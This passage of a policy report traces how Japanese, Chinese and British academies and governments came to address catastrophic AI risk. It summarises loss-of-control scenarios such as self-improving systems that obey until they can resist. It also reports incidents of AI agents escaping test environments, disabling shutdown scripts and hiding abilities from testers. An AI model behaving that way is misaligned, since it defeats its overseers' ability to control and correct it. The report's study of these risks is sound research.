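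One of the academy's examples for this recommendation was a patented method for connecting AI agents. The team that developed it is now the biomedical information department at the Institute of Science Tokyo, where Yoshikazu Nakajima, one of the organisers of the academy's project, works. The academy said that its authors had taken great care not to favour their own institutions, and the method may well be good, but someone without a connection to it would have been a better judge.

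Nakajima returned to the subject at an academy event in April 2026. *AI汎用化の潮流と倫理* ("The Trend towards General AI and Ethics") (Nakajima, 2026) described a shift from using AI skilfully to entrusting it with tasks, and proposed a new way to decide what counts as an information leak in this period. Leaks are a concern, but people increasingly need to be able to stop AI as they hand more work over to it.

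### Did the reports influence Japan's AI policy?

The government had its own advisers on AI well before either academy reported. The AI Strategic Council, a panel of experts under the Cabinet Office, first met in May 2023. In August 2024, just as the Science Council's committee began drafting, the government set up the AI Policy Study Group under the Strategic Council to consider new legislation.

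| Date | Government | Academies |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | | Engineering Academy project begins |
| May 2023 | AI Strategic Council first meets; Japan launches G7 talks on AI | |
| October 2023 | G7 agrees a voluntary code for AI developers | |
| February 2024 | Japan AI Safety Institute opens | |
| August 2024 | AI Policy Study Group begins | Science Council begins most of its drafting |
| February 2025 | Study group publishes interim report; cabinet approves AI bill on the 28th | Engineering Academy reports on the 13th, Science Council on the 27th |
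| June 2025 | AI Promotion Act takes effect | |
| December 2025 | Cabinet approves the basic plan on AI | |

Both reports came too late to shape the Act or to put catastrophic risk on the agenda. In its code of October 2023, which Japan led as chair, the G7 had already asked developers to consider chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as models that copy themselves. The Japan AI Safety Institute, which works on methods for evaluating AI, opened a year before the academies reported. Japan had therefore reached the third step on the scale of uptake (staff and voluntary standards) without the academies' help.

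Where the academies and the government use the same wording, the academies mostly seem to have taken it from the government. The Science Council cited the study group's interim report, which had called for stronger central coordination and a law to ensure safety. The Council also called for "agile" governance, on which the economy ministry had published a guide in 2021. Habuka had worked on digital governance at the ministry before he contributed to the Council's text. He may have brought the idea with him, although many people in Japanese AI policy were using the phrase by 2025.

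Some of the same people took part in the academies' and the government's work on AI, but this is weaker evidence of the academies' influence than it looks. Yutaka Matsuo, a well-known AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, chaired the government's AI Strategic Council and was a member of the Engineering Academy's project. But the academy's records show him at only two of the project's seven full meetings, both in autumn 2022, before ChatGPT was released and before the Strategic Council existed. Masaru Kitsuregawa, another member of the project, gave the opening address when the Science Council presented its recommendation at a public symposium in July 2025. Japan has fairly few senior AI researchers, so some of them are involved with several bodies regardless of which one had an idea first.

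There are also simpler explanations for the Act. The European Union had passed a law on AI, ChatGPT had made the subject urgent, and the government wanted to catch up with the United States and China. Nakayama's paper on Japanese AI law, *AI技術をめぐる日本の科学技術法政策の動向と本質的課題* (2025), describes the Act as an attempt to address the risks while promoting research and use. The Act lets the government investigate harmful cases and give guidance, but sets no fines. The dangers listed in it include crime, leaks of personal information and copyright infringement. The Science Council's summary covers many of the same dangers, as did almost everyone else writing about generative AI at the time. The Act doesn't create a binding duty to prevent catastrophe, so Japan has not reached the fourth step.

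Academy influence is more likely in the basic plan, because the government wrote it after both reports. Its four policies are to speed up the use of AI, strengthen development in Japan, lead on governance and help society adapt. They resemble the Science Council's four groups, but most national AI strategies have similar headings. A commitment to quick compensation for victims of AI accidents would be more convincing evidence.

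Most likely, the ministries' panels supplied most of the ideas and the academies arranged some of the same ones into longer reports. The panels had practical advantages because officials chose their members and questions, ran their meetings, and could turn a conclusion into a bill within weeks. The Science Council's paragraph on off switches contained something the Act did not, but a busy official would have had to read the full text to find it.

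### The Science Council's dispute with the government

The Science Council was also on bad terms with the government. A 1948 law made it a state body that carried out its duties independently. Under later rules, the Council nominated its members and the prime minister appointed them. The government told parliament in 1983 that these appointments would be a formality. In 2020, Prime Minister Yoshihide Suga refused to appoint six of 105 nominees. All six worked in law, the humanities or the social sciences, and several had criticised government bills on security or policing.

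Suga said he had considered the need for the Council to take a broad view, and would not discuss individuals. The government argued that members were public officials paid from taxes, so the prime minister did not have to accept every name. The Council asked the government to explain its decision and appoint the six, but it did neither. Many academics thought the government was punishing critics. The Council's opposition to military research, which it had renewed in 2017, had already strained its relations with the government.

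The government then proposed to turn the Council into a corporation separate from the state. It argued that this would make the Council more independent, since the Council could choose its own members and seek other funding. The government also wanted outside checks on the Council's management, because the public would still provide much of its funding. On 18 February 2025, nine days before the AI recommendation came out, six former presidents of the Council asked Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba to withdraw the plan. They objected that it would abolish the law protecting the Council's independence and its choice of members, and fundamentally change the institution.

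Parliament passed the reform in June 2025, and it took effect on 1 October 2026. The Council now elects its own members, so a prime minister can no longer block a nominee as Suga did. But the prime minister appoints its auditors and evaluators, and the Council had objected that these powers could give the government a new way to pressure it. The reform has been in effect for only a few months, so it is too early to tell whether the Council was right.

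The dispute may have made the Council more cautious about AI. Its committee drafted the recommendation while a government panel was finishing its plans for the reform, which gave the committee a reason to look useful and avoid seeming alarmist. The committee also left out military AI, the subject most likely to reopen the old argument. But it left out self-driving cars and medical robots too, and there is no direct evidence that it softened anything for political reasons.

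Independence would make a warning from the Science Council more credible, since nobody could say ministers had ordered it. It might also make the warning easier to ignore, because ministers have panels they trust more. Nor does independence make an academy look for catastrophic risks. The Engineering Academy, a private body with a private grant and none of the Science Council's troubles, was less worried than the Council.

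## How warnings moved from Chinese academicians into official documents

China's academies have much closer ties to the state than Japan's, yet some of their members have given far blunter warnings about AI. In 2021 Gao Wen, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering who had lectured the country's top leaders on AI three years earlier, co-wrote a paper arguing that runaway self-improvement by an AI system would by default end in catastrophe. By September 2026 a Chinese standards committee was also writing about self-improving AI. The members' warnings came before most of the official texts, but it is much less clear that they caused those texts, and there is no sign that either academy adopted the warnings as its own view.

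### Ways to reach the leadership

The most prestigious route is a lecture to the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials who lead the Communist Party. According to a translator's note to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025), the Politburo under Xi Jinping has held a study session roughly every six weeks, each on a single subject. One or more experts from universities or think tanks give a lecture, and Xi makes a speech. AI has been the subject twice, with lectures by Gao in October 2018 and by Zheng Nanning, another member of the engineering academy, in April 2025. Like a commissioned study, an invitation to lecture is poor evidence that academicians set the agenda, though a lecturer may still affect how the leaders think about the subject.

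Ministries also have expert committees, which get less attention but may matter more because their members write texts that officials publish. Sheehan (2024) argues in *China’s Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that senior scientists often have a stronger voice in policy discussions in China than in the United States. Technology executives dominate much of the American debate. Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate, while academics fill the government's advisory bodies and officials consult them on new policies.

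Sheehan has also written about a "world of ideas" that inspires and frames Chinese policy, according to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers. The essay advises readers that such people generally avoid contradicting the party and sometimes repeat a message from officials, but have considerable freedom to say what they think when the leadership has not settled on a view.

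Other observers give the experts less credit. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said academics were still debating AI governance intensely after the government had become more cautious about new laws, and judged that many of their discussions had "limited influence on actual policymaking". Both accounts could be right. When officials want to write about a risk, experts can supply the concepts and phrases they need, but debate among experts does not make officials want to write about it.

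Academicians can also write to the leadership privately, as the four who proposed the 863 programme did. Technical standards are a slower route. TC260, the standards committee, involves universities, laboratories and companies, so a researcher worried about a particular danger can suggest a paragraph on it.

### Gao Wen's paper on artificial general intelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can handle many kinds of intellectual task rather than one. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) explained how AGI might escape control. Its seven authors included Gao and Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who has led the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory.

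Liu and colleagues begin their argument with an AI system that people can design and control well. The system then starts to design its own improvements, perhaps much more efficiently than people could. Each improvement makes it better at producing the next, so it soon goes far beyond what people can understand. The system obeys while it is weak because it has to, but it might stop once it surpasses people in every ability, a change that the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn". Early tests may not reveal this danger, because a capable system can adapt its behaviour to its situation. Liu and colleagues concluded that if such an intelligence explosion occurred, "the default result will inevitably be catastrophic".

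For the research stage, they proposed that scientists learn to explain how models reach their decisions and that developers write explicit rules limiting what a system may do. Monitoring software would check the system's actions, and an outside mechanism would interrupt any that departed from human values. They also wanted standard designs, training methods and datasets.

For the stage when people start using AGI, Liu and colleagues considered how to shape the system's motives. They took four options from Bostrom: state its goals directly, limit its ambitions, start with a system whose motives are acceptable and make it smarter, or give it a procedure for working out what it ought to do. They saw problems with these options. For example, a system with the goal of making people smile might stimulate their facial muscles instead of making them happy.

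*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* calls the paper "rather meandering" and perhaps confused. It finds that the authors treat consciousness in one place as something that helps a machine learn, and in another as what makes it dangerous. They also recommend evolutionary algorithms as a feasible way to give AGI human values, then suggest that only a simulation of an entire brain could reproduce those values. These are fair criticisms of the countermeasures, but they don't undermine the argument about self-improvement, which requires only a system that can design better systems, whether or not it is conscious.

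The Chinese Academy of Engineering published the paper in its own Chinese-language journal and funded it through one of its advisory projects. The project's title translates roughly as "development strategy for the safety and independent controllability of new-generation AI". The project, which was at least partly about freeing China from foreign suppliers, produced one of the country's earliest substantial discussions of AGI risk.

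That is more institutional backing than a conference speech would have, but it does not make the seven authors' conclusions the academy's position, and they did not claim to speak for their colleagues. Liu and colleagues complained that Chinese academics and companies were paying more attention to developing AI than to making AGI safe. If the project sent its own advice to the government, that advice has not become public.

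Gao's influence is also easy to exaggerate. He lectured the Politburo almost three years before the paper appeared, so the lecture cannot show that the paper reached the leadership. According to Sheehan, Gao told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2024 that AGI was a distant possibility. That is consistent with the paper, since a danger can be both catastrophic and far off, but an official who heard him would have had little reason to act quickly.

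### Andrew Yao and the international dialogues

Andrew Yao has spoken about AI safety with more urgency. He is a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and he won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, for work in the United States. Xi has praised his research in a public letter. Yao began mentioning AI safety in public talks around 2020 and mentioned it much more often from 2023.

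In October 2023 Yao joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others in writing *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which warned of large-scale loss of life and possible human extinction. It called on the big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. At the same 2024 Shanghai conference where Gao was so relaxed, Yao said that people had found a way to create a far more powerful species and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated" (quoted in Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

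Yao is also one of the main conveners of the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The first took place in October 2023. The second, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that developers of frontier AI should not cross. The scientists signed it as individuals, and the signatories included the head of Zhipu AI, a leading Chinese developer.

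Xue Lan, a technology policy scholar at Tsinghua, is the best personal link between the warnings and the official texts. He co-wrote the 2023 paper with Yao and signed two of the first three statements from the dialogues. He also chaired the science ministry's expert committee on AI governance, which had called for human control of AI in 2021. His official work therefore came before his best-known public warnings. He may have held the same views all along, but the dates are not evidence that an outside campaign persuaded the committee.

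Other academicians worry about different things. Zhang Bo, a founder of Chinese AI research and a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said in 2022 that people had already lost control of machines whose intelligence was still rudimentary, meaning that neural networks were unreliable and hard to direct. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, he considered fraud using faked video a serious present danger but dismissed the risk of people using AI to create weapons. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security technology, so he has a commercial reason to stress flaws in existing systems.

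### The official record from 2021 to 2025

The word *anquan* can mean either "safety" or "security", which makes these warnings harder to trace in government documents. Sheehan writes "safety/security" when the context does not show which is meant. Even the English abstract of Gao's paper refers to "security risks", although he and his co-authors mainly feared what the machine itself might do.

The surrounding text often helps identify which risk officials mean. If they recommend an emergency stop, for example, they probably have loss of control in mind. The table places six texts and speeches on the four-step scale of uptake.

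| Date | Text or speech | Relevant content | Step |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Ethical norms from the science ministry's expert committee | Keep AI under human control | 2: policy, but from one ministry |
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative, introduced by Xi | The same principle | 2: foreign policy |
| July 2024 | Decision of the party's Third Plenum | Create an oversight system for AI *anquan* | 2: policy for the whole government |
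| September 2024 | AI Safety Governance Framework 1.0 | AI might copy itself and compete with people for control | 3: voluntary guidance |
| April 2025 | Xi's speech to the Politburo | "Unprecedented" risks; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | 1: speech |
| September 2025 | AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Weapons misuse and loss of control, with countermeasures | 3: voluntary guidance |

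The 2021 norms were the first hint that loss of control had entered policy discussions. But the binding rules that China introduced over the following year, on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, mostly controlled what people could see online. Companies had to complete *anquan* evaluations, which checked for politically sensitive content and violations of economic or social rights. By 2022 Chinese law required AI to be *anquan*, but this requirement had little to do with preventing catastrophes.

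The Third Plenum is a meeting at which the party's leaders set economic and social policy for about five years. Its decision contained one clause on AI oversight, in a section on public safety that also covered disasters, food and drugs, and biological hazards. Sheehan infers from this placement that the leaders had large-scale threats to the public in mind, especially since they dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere. The party's follow-up documents were less clear. Its official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an article in *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, called for research on keeping large general-purpose models safe and controllable.

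The two frameworks come from TC260. In the first, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), the committee wrote that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. In the second, it added that an unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence could come first. This is close to the scenario in Gao's paper, and the mention of self-awareness recalls the paper's concern with consciousness. The resemblance does not show that anyone on the committee had read Gao, because Bostrom's book had made the same scenario famous years earlier.

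*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes Framework 2.0 in detail. The framework covers nearly thirty risks, including a "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities of nuclear, biological, chemical, and missile weapons". Despite the wording, this risk is about misuse, since terrorists might get dangerous knowledge from an AI system. TC260 suggested keeping sensitive material on these weapons out of the training data.

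The drafters dealt with loss of control over AI itself mainly in an appendix on trustworthy AI, where it comes first. They wanted people to keep the final say at critical stages, and proposed circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. One-click control would help much more against a system that malfunctions openly than against the one in Gao's paper, which behaves well until it is strong enough to resist.

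Framework 2.0 has no legal force, but TC260's earlier work suggests that parts of it could gain it. Four months after the first version, the committee published a draft list of the technical standards needed to implement it, and standards for labelling AI-generated content were in effect by October 2025. Ten days after the second version, the committee invited organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer found, however, that China gave more weight to AI's opportunities than to its dangers, in both rhetoric and practice.

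### Did the scientists change what Xi said in 2025?

The Politburo session of April 2025 is a good test of the academicians' influence because one of them, Zheng, was there. Xinhua reported that he lectured and made suggestions, which the leaders discussed, but nobody has published what he said. Xi then spoke, and one of the six paragraphs summarising his speech is about risk. The rest deal with subjects such as chips, software, data, industry, education and help for poorer countries.

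In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of comments by China specialists, Scott Singer called the speech Xi's "most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns to date". Singer expected regulation to follow soon. He also thought Xi's description of AI as a public good for humanity came from statements such as the one scientists signed at the international dialogues in Venice in 2024.

Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou, of the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI, agreed that the tone was new. The leadership had never called AI risks "unprecedented", and such summaries usually give safety a sentence or two rather than a whole paragraph. But they pointed out that leaders had been asking for "safe, reliable, and controllable" AI since the 2018 session. The 2021 ethical norms and the February 2025 revision of the national emergency plan already mentioned similar monitoring and emergency systems.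 They thought Xi was amplifying existing priorities rather than changing them.

Helen Toner, of CSET, was struck mostly by how little had changed. The official summary did not mention large language models, AI agents or AGI. She also took the choice of Zheng, who made his name in computer vision and pattern recognition, as a sign that the leaders were not especially interested in the newest systems.

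Toner makes a good point about the lecturer, though it may be weaker evidence of the lecture's subject than she thought. Zheng had worked on AI 2.0 and advised on the 2017 plan, so the party may simply have invited someone it already trusted. As an expert on computer vision, he could still have warned about AGI, but nothing in the published record indicates that he did.

The wording is weak evidence too. Xue had led the drafting of a 2024 report that called AI *safety* a global public good, meaning that governments should pay for safety research and share the results. But Xi applied the term to AI itself, in a passage about helping developing countries develop their technology. Chinese leaders also used the phrase well before these scientists did. In 2020, for example, Xi promised to make a Chinese Covid-19 vaccine a global public good.

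The scientists' warnings came before the speech, but by then senior officials were also giving warnings. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) noted that one of the party's top seven leaders had spoken against unrestrained AI competition at Davos early that year. In March, the Chinese ambassador to Washington compared AI to Pandora's box. A simpler explanation for the session's timing is that the Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivalled the best American ones, and the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips.

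By 2025, the scientists had probably helped make it normal for Chinese leaders to mention AI risk, but there is no good evidence that Zheng's lecture, or any other particular warning, led to Xi's paragraph on it. The principle that AI should always remain under human control has a clearer history. Xue's committee wrote it into the 2021 norms, and Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it almost word for word in 2023. The leadership seems to have taken its wording from the committee, although many people had called for human control of AI before 2021.

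### Political control, diplomacy and rivalry

Sheehan and Singer note that an AI system beyond human control would also be beyond the Communist Party's control. Party leaders do not need a computer scientist to explain why that would be bad. The party had spent years building a system to manage information online, and chatbots threatened that system as soon as they became popular. Officials concerned about this threat could have become interested in uncontrollable AI on their own.

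Chinese officials also had a diplomatic reason to discuss AI risks. They have repeatedly worried that other countries might write the rules for AI without them. By sending a vice-minister to Britain's Bletchley summit in November 2023 and signing its declaration on frontier AI, China stayed involved in international discussions, whether or not Beijing shared the other participants' fears. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced the month before, was explicitly about international rules. Framework 2.0 is harder to explain this way, because TC260 released it during a domestic cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations a week later.

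Rivalry with the United States has pushed China toward both speed and caution on AI. Policy advisers like to say that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security", which is an argument for building powerful AI quickly. But powerful American models also frighten Chinese officials. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure, according to The Straits Times. He proposed strengthening AI *anquan*. He was mainly concerned about a foreign country's cyber weapons, which are a separate problem from an AI system turning against its own developers.

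Real incidents may have been more persuasive than any of this. In July 2026 OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around the restrictions of a British government test. Academicians describing such behaviour in 2021 had to rely on philosophy and thought experiments, but by 2026 officials could read about it in the news.

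### The China AI Safety and Development Association

The clearest success of the scientists who warned about catastrophe is the China AI Safety and Development Association, which made its public debut at the AI summit in Paris in February 2025 as China's counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Drawing on dozens of interviews, Singer and colleagues trace it to a small group of well-connected people. The group included Yao, Xue and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs. It also included Zeng Yi, who works at a research institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and has warned the UN Security Council that AI could cause human extinction.

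Britain and the United States had announced their institutes in November 2023, and the Chinese group wanted something similar. During 2024 several organisations in Beijing and Shanghai competed for the role. The association became a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and think tanks under the industry ministry, so the government did not have to choose between the competitors. The two national academies did not lead the association, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

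At its launch, the association called for early warnings about AI systems that "may pose catastrophic or existential risks to humans", but it had few means of providing them. As of June 2025, Singer and colleagues could find no separate staff, research team or budget, and its website was only in English. The British institute began with about £50 million a year and had more than 100 staff. Some of the Chinese association's members were testing models for dangerous abilities, but they had begun doing so before they joined. The association therefore barely reached the third step on the scale of uptake.

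Its name also suggests that it was designed for two audiences, since "safety" comes before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions, while its leaders were sincerely worried about catastrophe. The association also gave those leaders a platform at home. That July, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, it hosted the World AI Conference's first plenary session on AI safety, where the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

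### From Framework 2.0 to late 2026

Work on standards continued in 2026, when TC260 set up a working group on AI safety and a think tank under the industry ministry added frontier risks to its safety tests, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. In May, the internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents that listed "operational loss of control" as a security risk. The agencies told developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and said users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions.

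Concordia AI announced the 2026 edition of its *State of AI Safety in China* report in its *AI Safety in China* newsletter on 14 July. Its other findings that year were less encouraging than the official documents. In May, its tests of frontier models showed that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August, it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

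A few days after the July report, Xi attended the World AI Conference for the first time. He said the authorities should pay close attention to the risks of AI and that AI should "always remain under human control". His remarks were only the first step on the scale, but they made the principle from the 2021 norms very hard for any Chinese official to ignore.

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) followed on 14 September. Its preface warns that AI is starting to improve itself and that people need to watch whether they will lose control of the technology's speed and direction. The committee also promised to study shared international norms for catastrophic AI risks. A separate box describes reported cases of models disabling the scripts meant to shut them down, hiding their abilities from testers, and breaking out of test environments into real systems.

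Gao and his co-authors had warned about most of this five years earlier. But TC260 attributed the examples to industry reports, and the same text makes promoting innovation the top priority. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) lists neither national academy among the drafting bodies. One drafting body, the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, is a think tank under the internet regulator, despite its English name. Individual academicians may have contributed through the universities and research institutes that also took part.

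By this time the two governments were also discussing AI directly. At their Beijing summit in May, Xi and President Trump agreed to hold official talks, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. The talks were an opportunity for China's scientists, but their involvement was not guaranteed. ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* says that foreign ministry officials, not technical experts, led the Chinese side at the only previous talks, which were held in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. In mid-October, after the two presidents had met again, Concordia AI was still asking what would come next.

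China had not reached the fourth step by then. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that a 2025 revision of the country's Cybersecurity Law mentioned AI but created no new binding obligations for developers. *AI Safety in China #21* notes that the first national standards on AI security focused on current harms. Experts have drafted possible AI laws, and a foreign ministry official said in August 2026 that China was speeding up its research on legislation. The May guidelines on agents come closest to imposing a duty, but they carry less force than a law and cover everyday failures as well as disasters.

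The courts have moved somewhat further on compensation. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, describes an opinion from the Supreme People's Court on harm caused by generative AI. For software, a victim has to show both harm and fault by the provider. According to the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care as their systems become more autonomous. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful, but a court can award compensation only after the damage, and no company could pay for a catastrophe.

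The most recent advice from academicians fits this policy. Wu Hequan, a telecommunications engineer and member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, gave an interview to a Chinese business newspaper on how to reduce the risks of AI agents. China Daily published excerpts in English on 1 March as *Humans must keep control of artificial intelligence* (2026), and the academy reposted them on its website under "CAE in Media". Wu was speaking for himself, but the repost shows that the academy was willing to publicise his views.

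Two months later the government's guidelines gave users the final say over agents. Wu may have encouraged the officials drafting them, but human control had been in official documents since 2021. He recommended something the government already supported, whereas Gao and his co-authors had raised a danger that Chinese policy had barely mentioned.

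## How Britain built its extreme-risk advice outside the academies

Britain's academies had very little to do with their government's sudden interest in catastrophic AI risk. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak discussed it with the heads of three AI companies in May 2023, and by November the government had announced its own institute to test AI models for dangers. The academies welcomed the summit that followed, offered to help, and asked ministers not to neglect more immediate harms.

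### The Downing Street meeting

Britain's first step, taken partly with industry in mind, was to set up a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. The government launched it in April 2023 with £100 million. A minister later told Parliament that its purpose was to help the country "adopt the next generation of safe AI". Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who knew the heads of the leading AI companies personally, helped design it. According to TIME, he modelled it on Britain's Covid vaccine taskforce.

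On 24 May Sunak met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic at Downing Street. Their joint statement, in the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), lists the risks they discussed as "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". This was the first time Sunak had publicly acknowledged that AI might threaten human existence, according to Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges ‘Existential’ Risk Of AI*.

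Sunak seems to have raised the subject himself. TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that he surprised his visitors by turning from economic opportunities to risks and asked why they had signed a statement comparing AI to pandemics and nuclear war. That statement became public only on 30 May, so either Sunak knew about it early or TIME's two sources have merged separate conversations. He also got the three companies to agree to let his officials test new models before release.

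It is hard to say who first made Sunak worry about AI. The New Statesman (2026) reports that Hassabis briefed him in 2023 on whether it posed an existential threat, but does not give the month. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report, traces the government's testing institute to the May meeting, but the taskforce that became the institute was already a month old. Its job changed after the meeting, and in September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce to make clear that it would evaluate risks to public safety and global security.

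Some of the people who gave the warnings were academy fellows. Hassabis is a fellow of both the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to speak freely about AI's dangers, is a fellow of the Royal Society. They spoke for themselves rather than for their academies, as did the Chinese academicians who wrote about runaway AI. Hassabis was probably included because he ran an AI company, since Altman and Amodei were included too and neither was a fellow.

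### A research team inside the government

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became the taskforce's chair in June and reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary. At the time, the science department employed one frontier AI researcher, who had three years of experience in the field. Eleven weeks later, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) announced that its researchers had more than 50 years of experience between them. By the end of October, the total was 150 years, according to Hogarth (2023).

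The taskforce's advisory board included AI researchers such as Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and security officials such as the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The taskforce's first partners included ARC Evals, which tests whether models can copy themselves and evade control, and the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the statement on extinction. None of the partners was a national academy. One board member chaired the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, but that body represents doctors' professional colleges and, unlike the Academy of Medical Sciences, has no elected fellowship.

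Older advisory bodies lost influence in the same period. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, urged the government to dissolve its AI Council of outside experts and have the taskforce report directly to the prime minister. The Record reported that ministers also disbanded the advisory board of the government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. Sunak evidently preferred directing his own team to having to consult committees.

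The team's access to AI models was less assured than his announcement suggested. Officials first asked the companies for their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and its developer's most valuable secret. The companies refused. Officials then decided they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and privately admitted that asking for the weights had been a mistake.

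The two sides then had to agree on how to keep the tests confidential. TIME reports that the companies promised not to log the government's tests on their servers, since a company that knew the questions could train its model to pass. In return, the testers kept classified information out of their prompts. For example, they tested whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus by asking it for detailed help with a harmless one.

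### The discussion paper and the summit

Sunak set out his case in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023), delivered on 26 October at the Royal Society's headquarters in London. He warned of chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and, in the most extreme cases, humanity losing control of AI completely. He quoted the statement on extinction, but said that people did not need to lose sleep over the risk and that some experts thought it would never happen. He then announced the AI Safety Institute, which would take over from the taskforce.

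He published the UK government's *Frontier AI*, a discussion paper on capabilities and risks, alongside the speech. The paper described two ways people might lose control of AI. They might hand more and more decisions to AI systems because the systems were cheaper or better, until taking the decisions back became too difficult. Or an AI system might increase its own influence, which would require both a tendency to do so and enough ability to overcome people's countermeasures. Officials saw early signs of relevant abilities, such as manipulation and hacking, but judged them too weak to pose a significant risk yet.

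None of the paper's 279 notes mentions a British academy. As evidence that experts were worried about loss of control, officials cited Hinton, Bengio and the statement on extinction. Elsewhere they cited AI companies, ARC Evals, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and critics who thought talk of extinction was a distraction. Officials don't cite everything they read, but with so many notes they had room to cite any academy report they found useful. At least two of the eight outside reviewers were academy fellows, Bengio and the safety engineer John McDermid. Another reviewer, Arvind Narayanan, later argued that estimates of extinction risk are too unreliable to guide policy.

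Officials also avoided the pressure to compromise that a committee faces when its members must agree. They wrote that many experts thought loss of control very unlikely, while many others thought it a real possibility, perhaps permanent and catastrophic. Nobody had to soften either position before signing, because the government stated that the paper was not its policy and did not represent the reviewers' views.

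Before the summit, Sunak pressed other governments to acknowledge that AI could cause "catastrophic harm", as Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable*. He largely succeeded. On 1 November 2023, at Bletchley Park, the European Union and 28 countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration that recognised the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to Hogarth (2024) in *AI Safety Institute*, nine companies also agreed to work with governments to test new models before and after release.

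In *Rishi Sunak's AI summit is a bold gamble*, Gill noted complaints about the summit's narrow guest list and "doom-laden" focus, but thought Sunak deserved credit for trying to lead. In about six months, Britain had gone from a first public mention of existential risk to a funded testing body, which took it to the third step on the scale of uptake.

### What the academies said in 2023

The Royal Society hosted an official preparatory meeting on science and AI safety the week before the summit. The science secretary, Michelle Donelan, attended along with scientists and technology experts. They identified "near-term" risks and considered how likely they were, and their conclusions fed into the discussions at Bletchley. The academy therefore had timely access to ministers but used it mainly to discuss risks other than extreme ones.

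Adrian Smith, then the Society's president, explained the choice after the summit. He acknowledged that some of the Society's own fellows had warned of existential risk, but he wanted people to "separate reality from the hype". He feared hype would distract them from privacy, biased decisions, misinformation and the effects of AI on work. The Society had already studied privacy technology and online misinformation, so it was also steering the debate towards subjects where it could contribute.

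The afternoon session was closer to the taskforce's work. Postgraduate students in health and climate science red-teamed Llama 2, a language model made by Meta, which meant playing the part of attackers and trying to get past its safeguards. Within a few hours they got it to produce false scientific claims about Covid-19 and climate change. The same month, the taskforce announced Rumman Chowdhury, who ran the session with Jutta Williams, as a research director.

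The exercise shows that an academy can test AI models. But Meta had already released Llama 2 for anyone to download, so the students could only find weaknesses that anyone else could find. They also tested the model for misinformation, which the Society had studied before, rather than for whether it would help with weapons.

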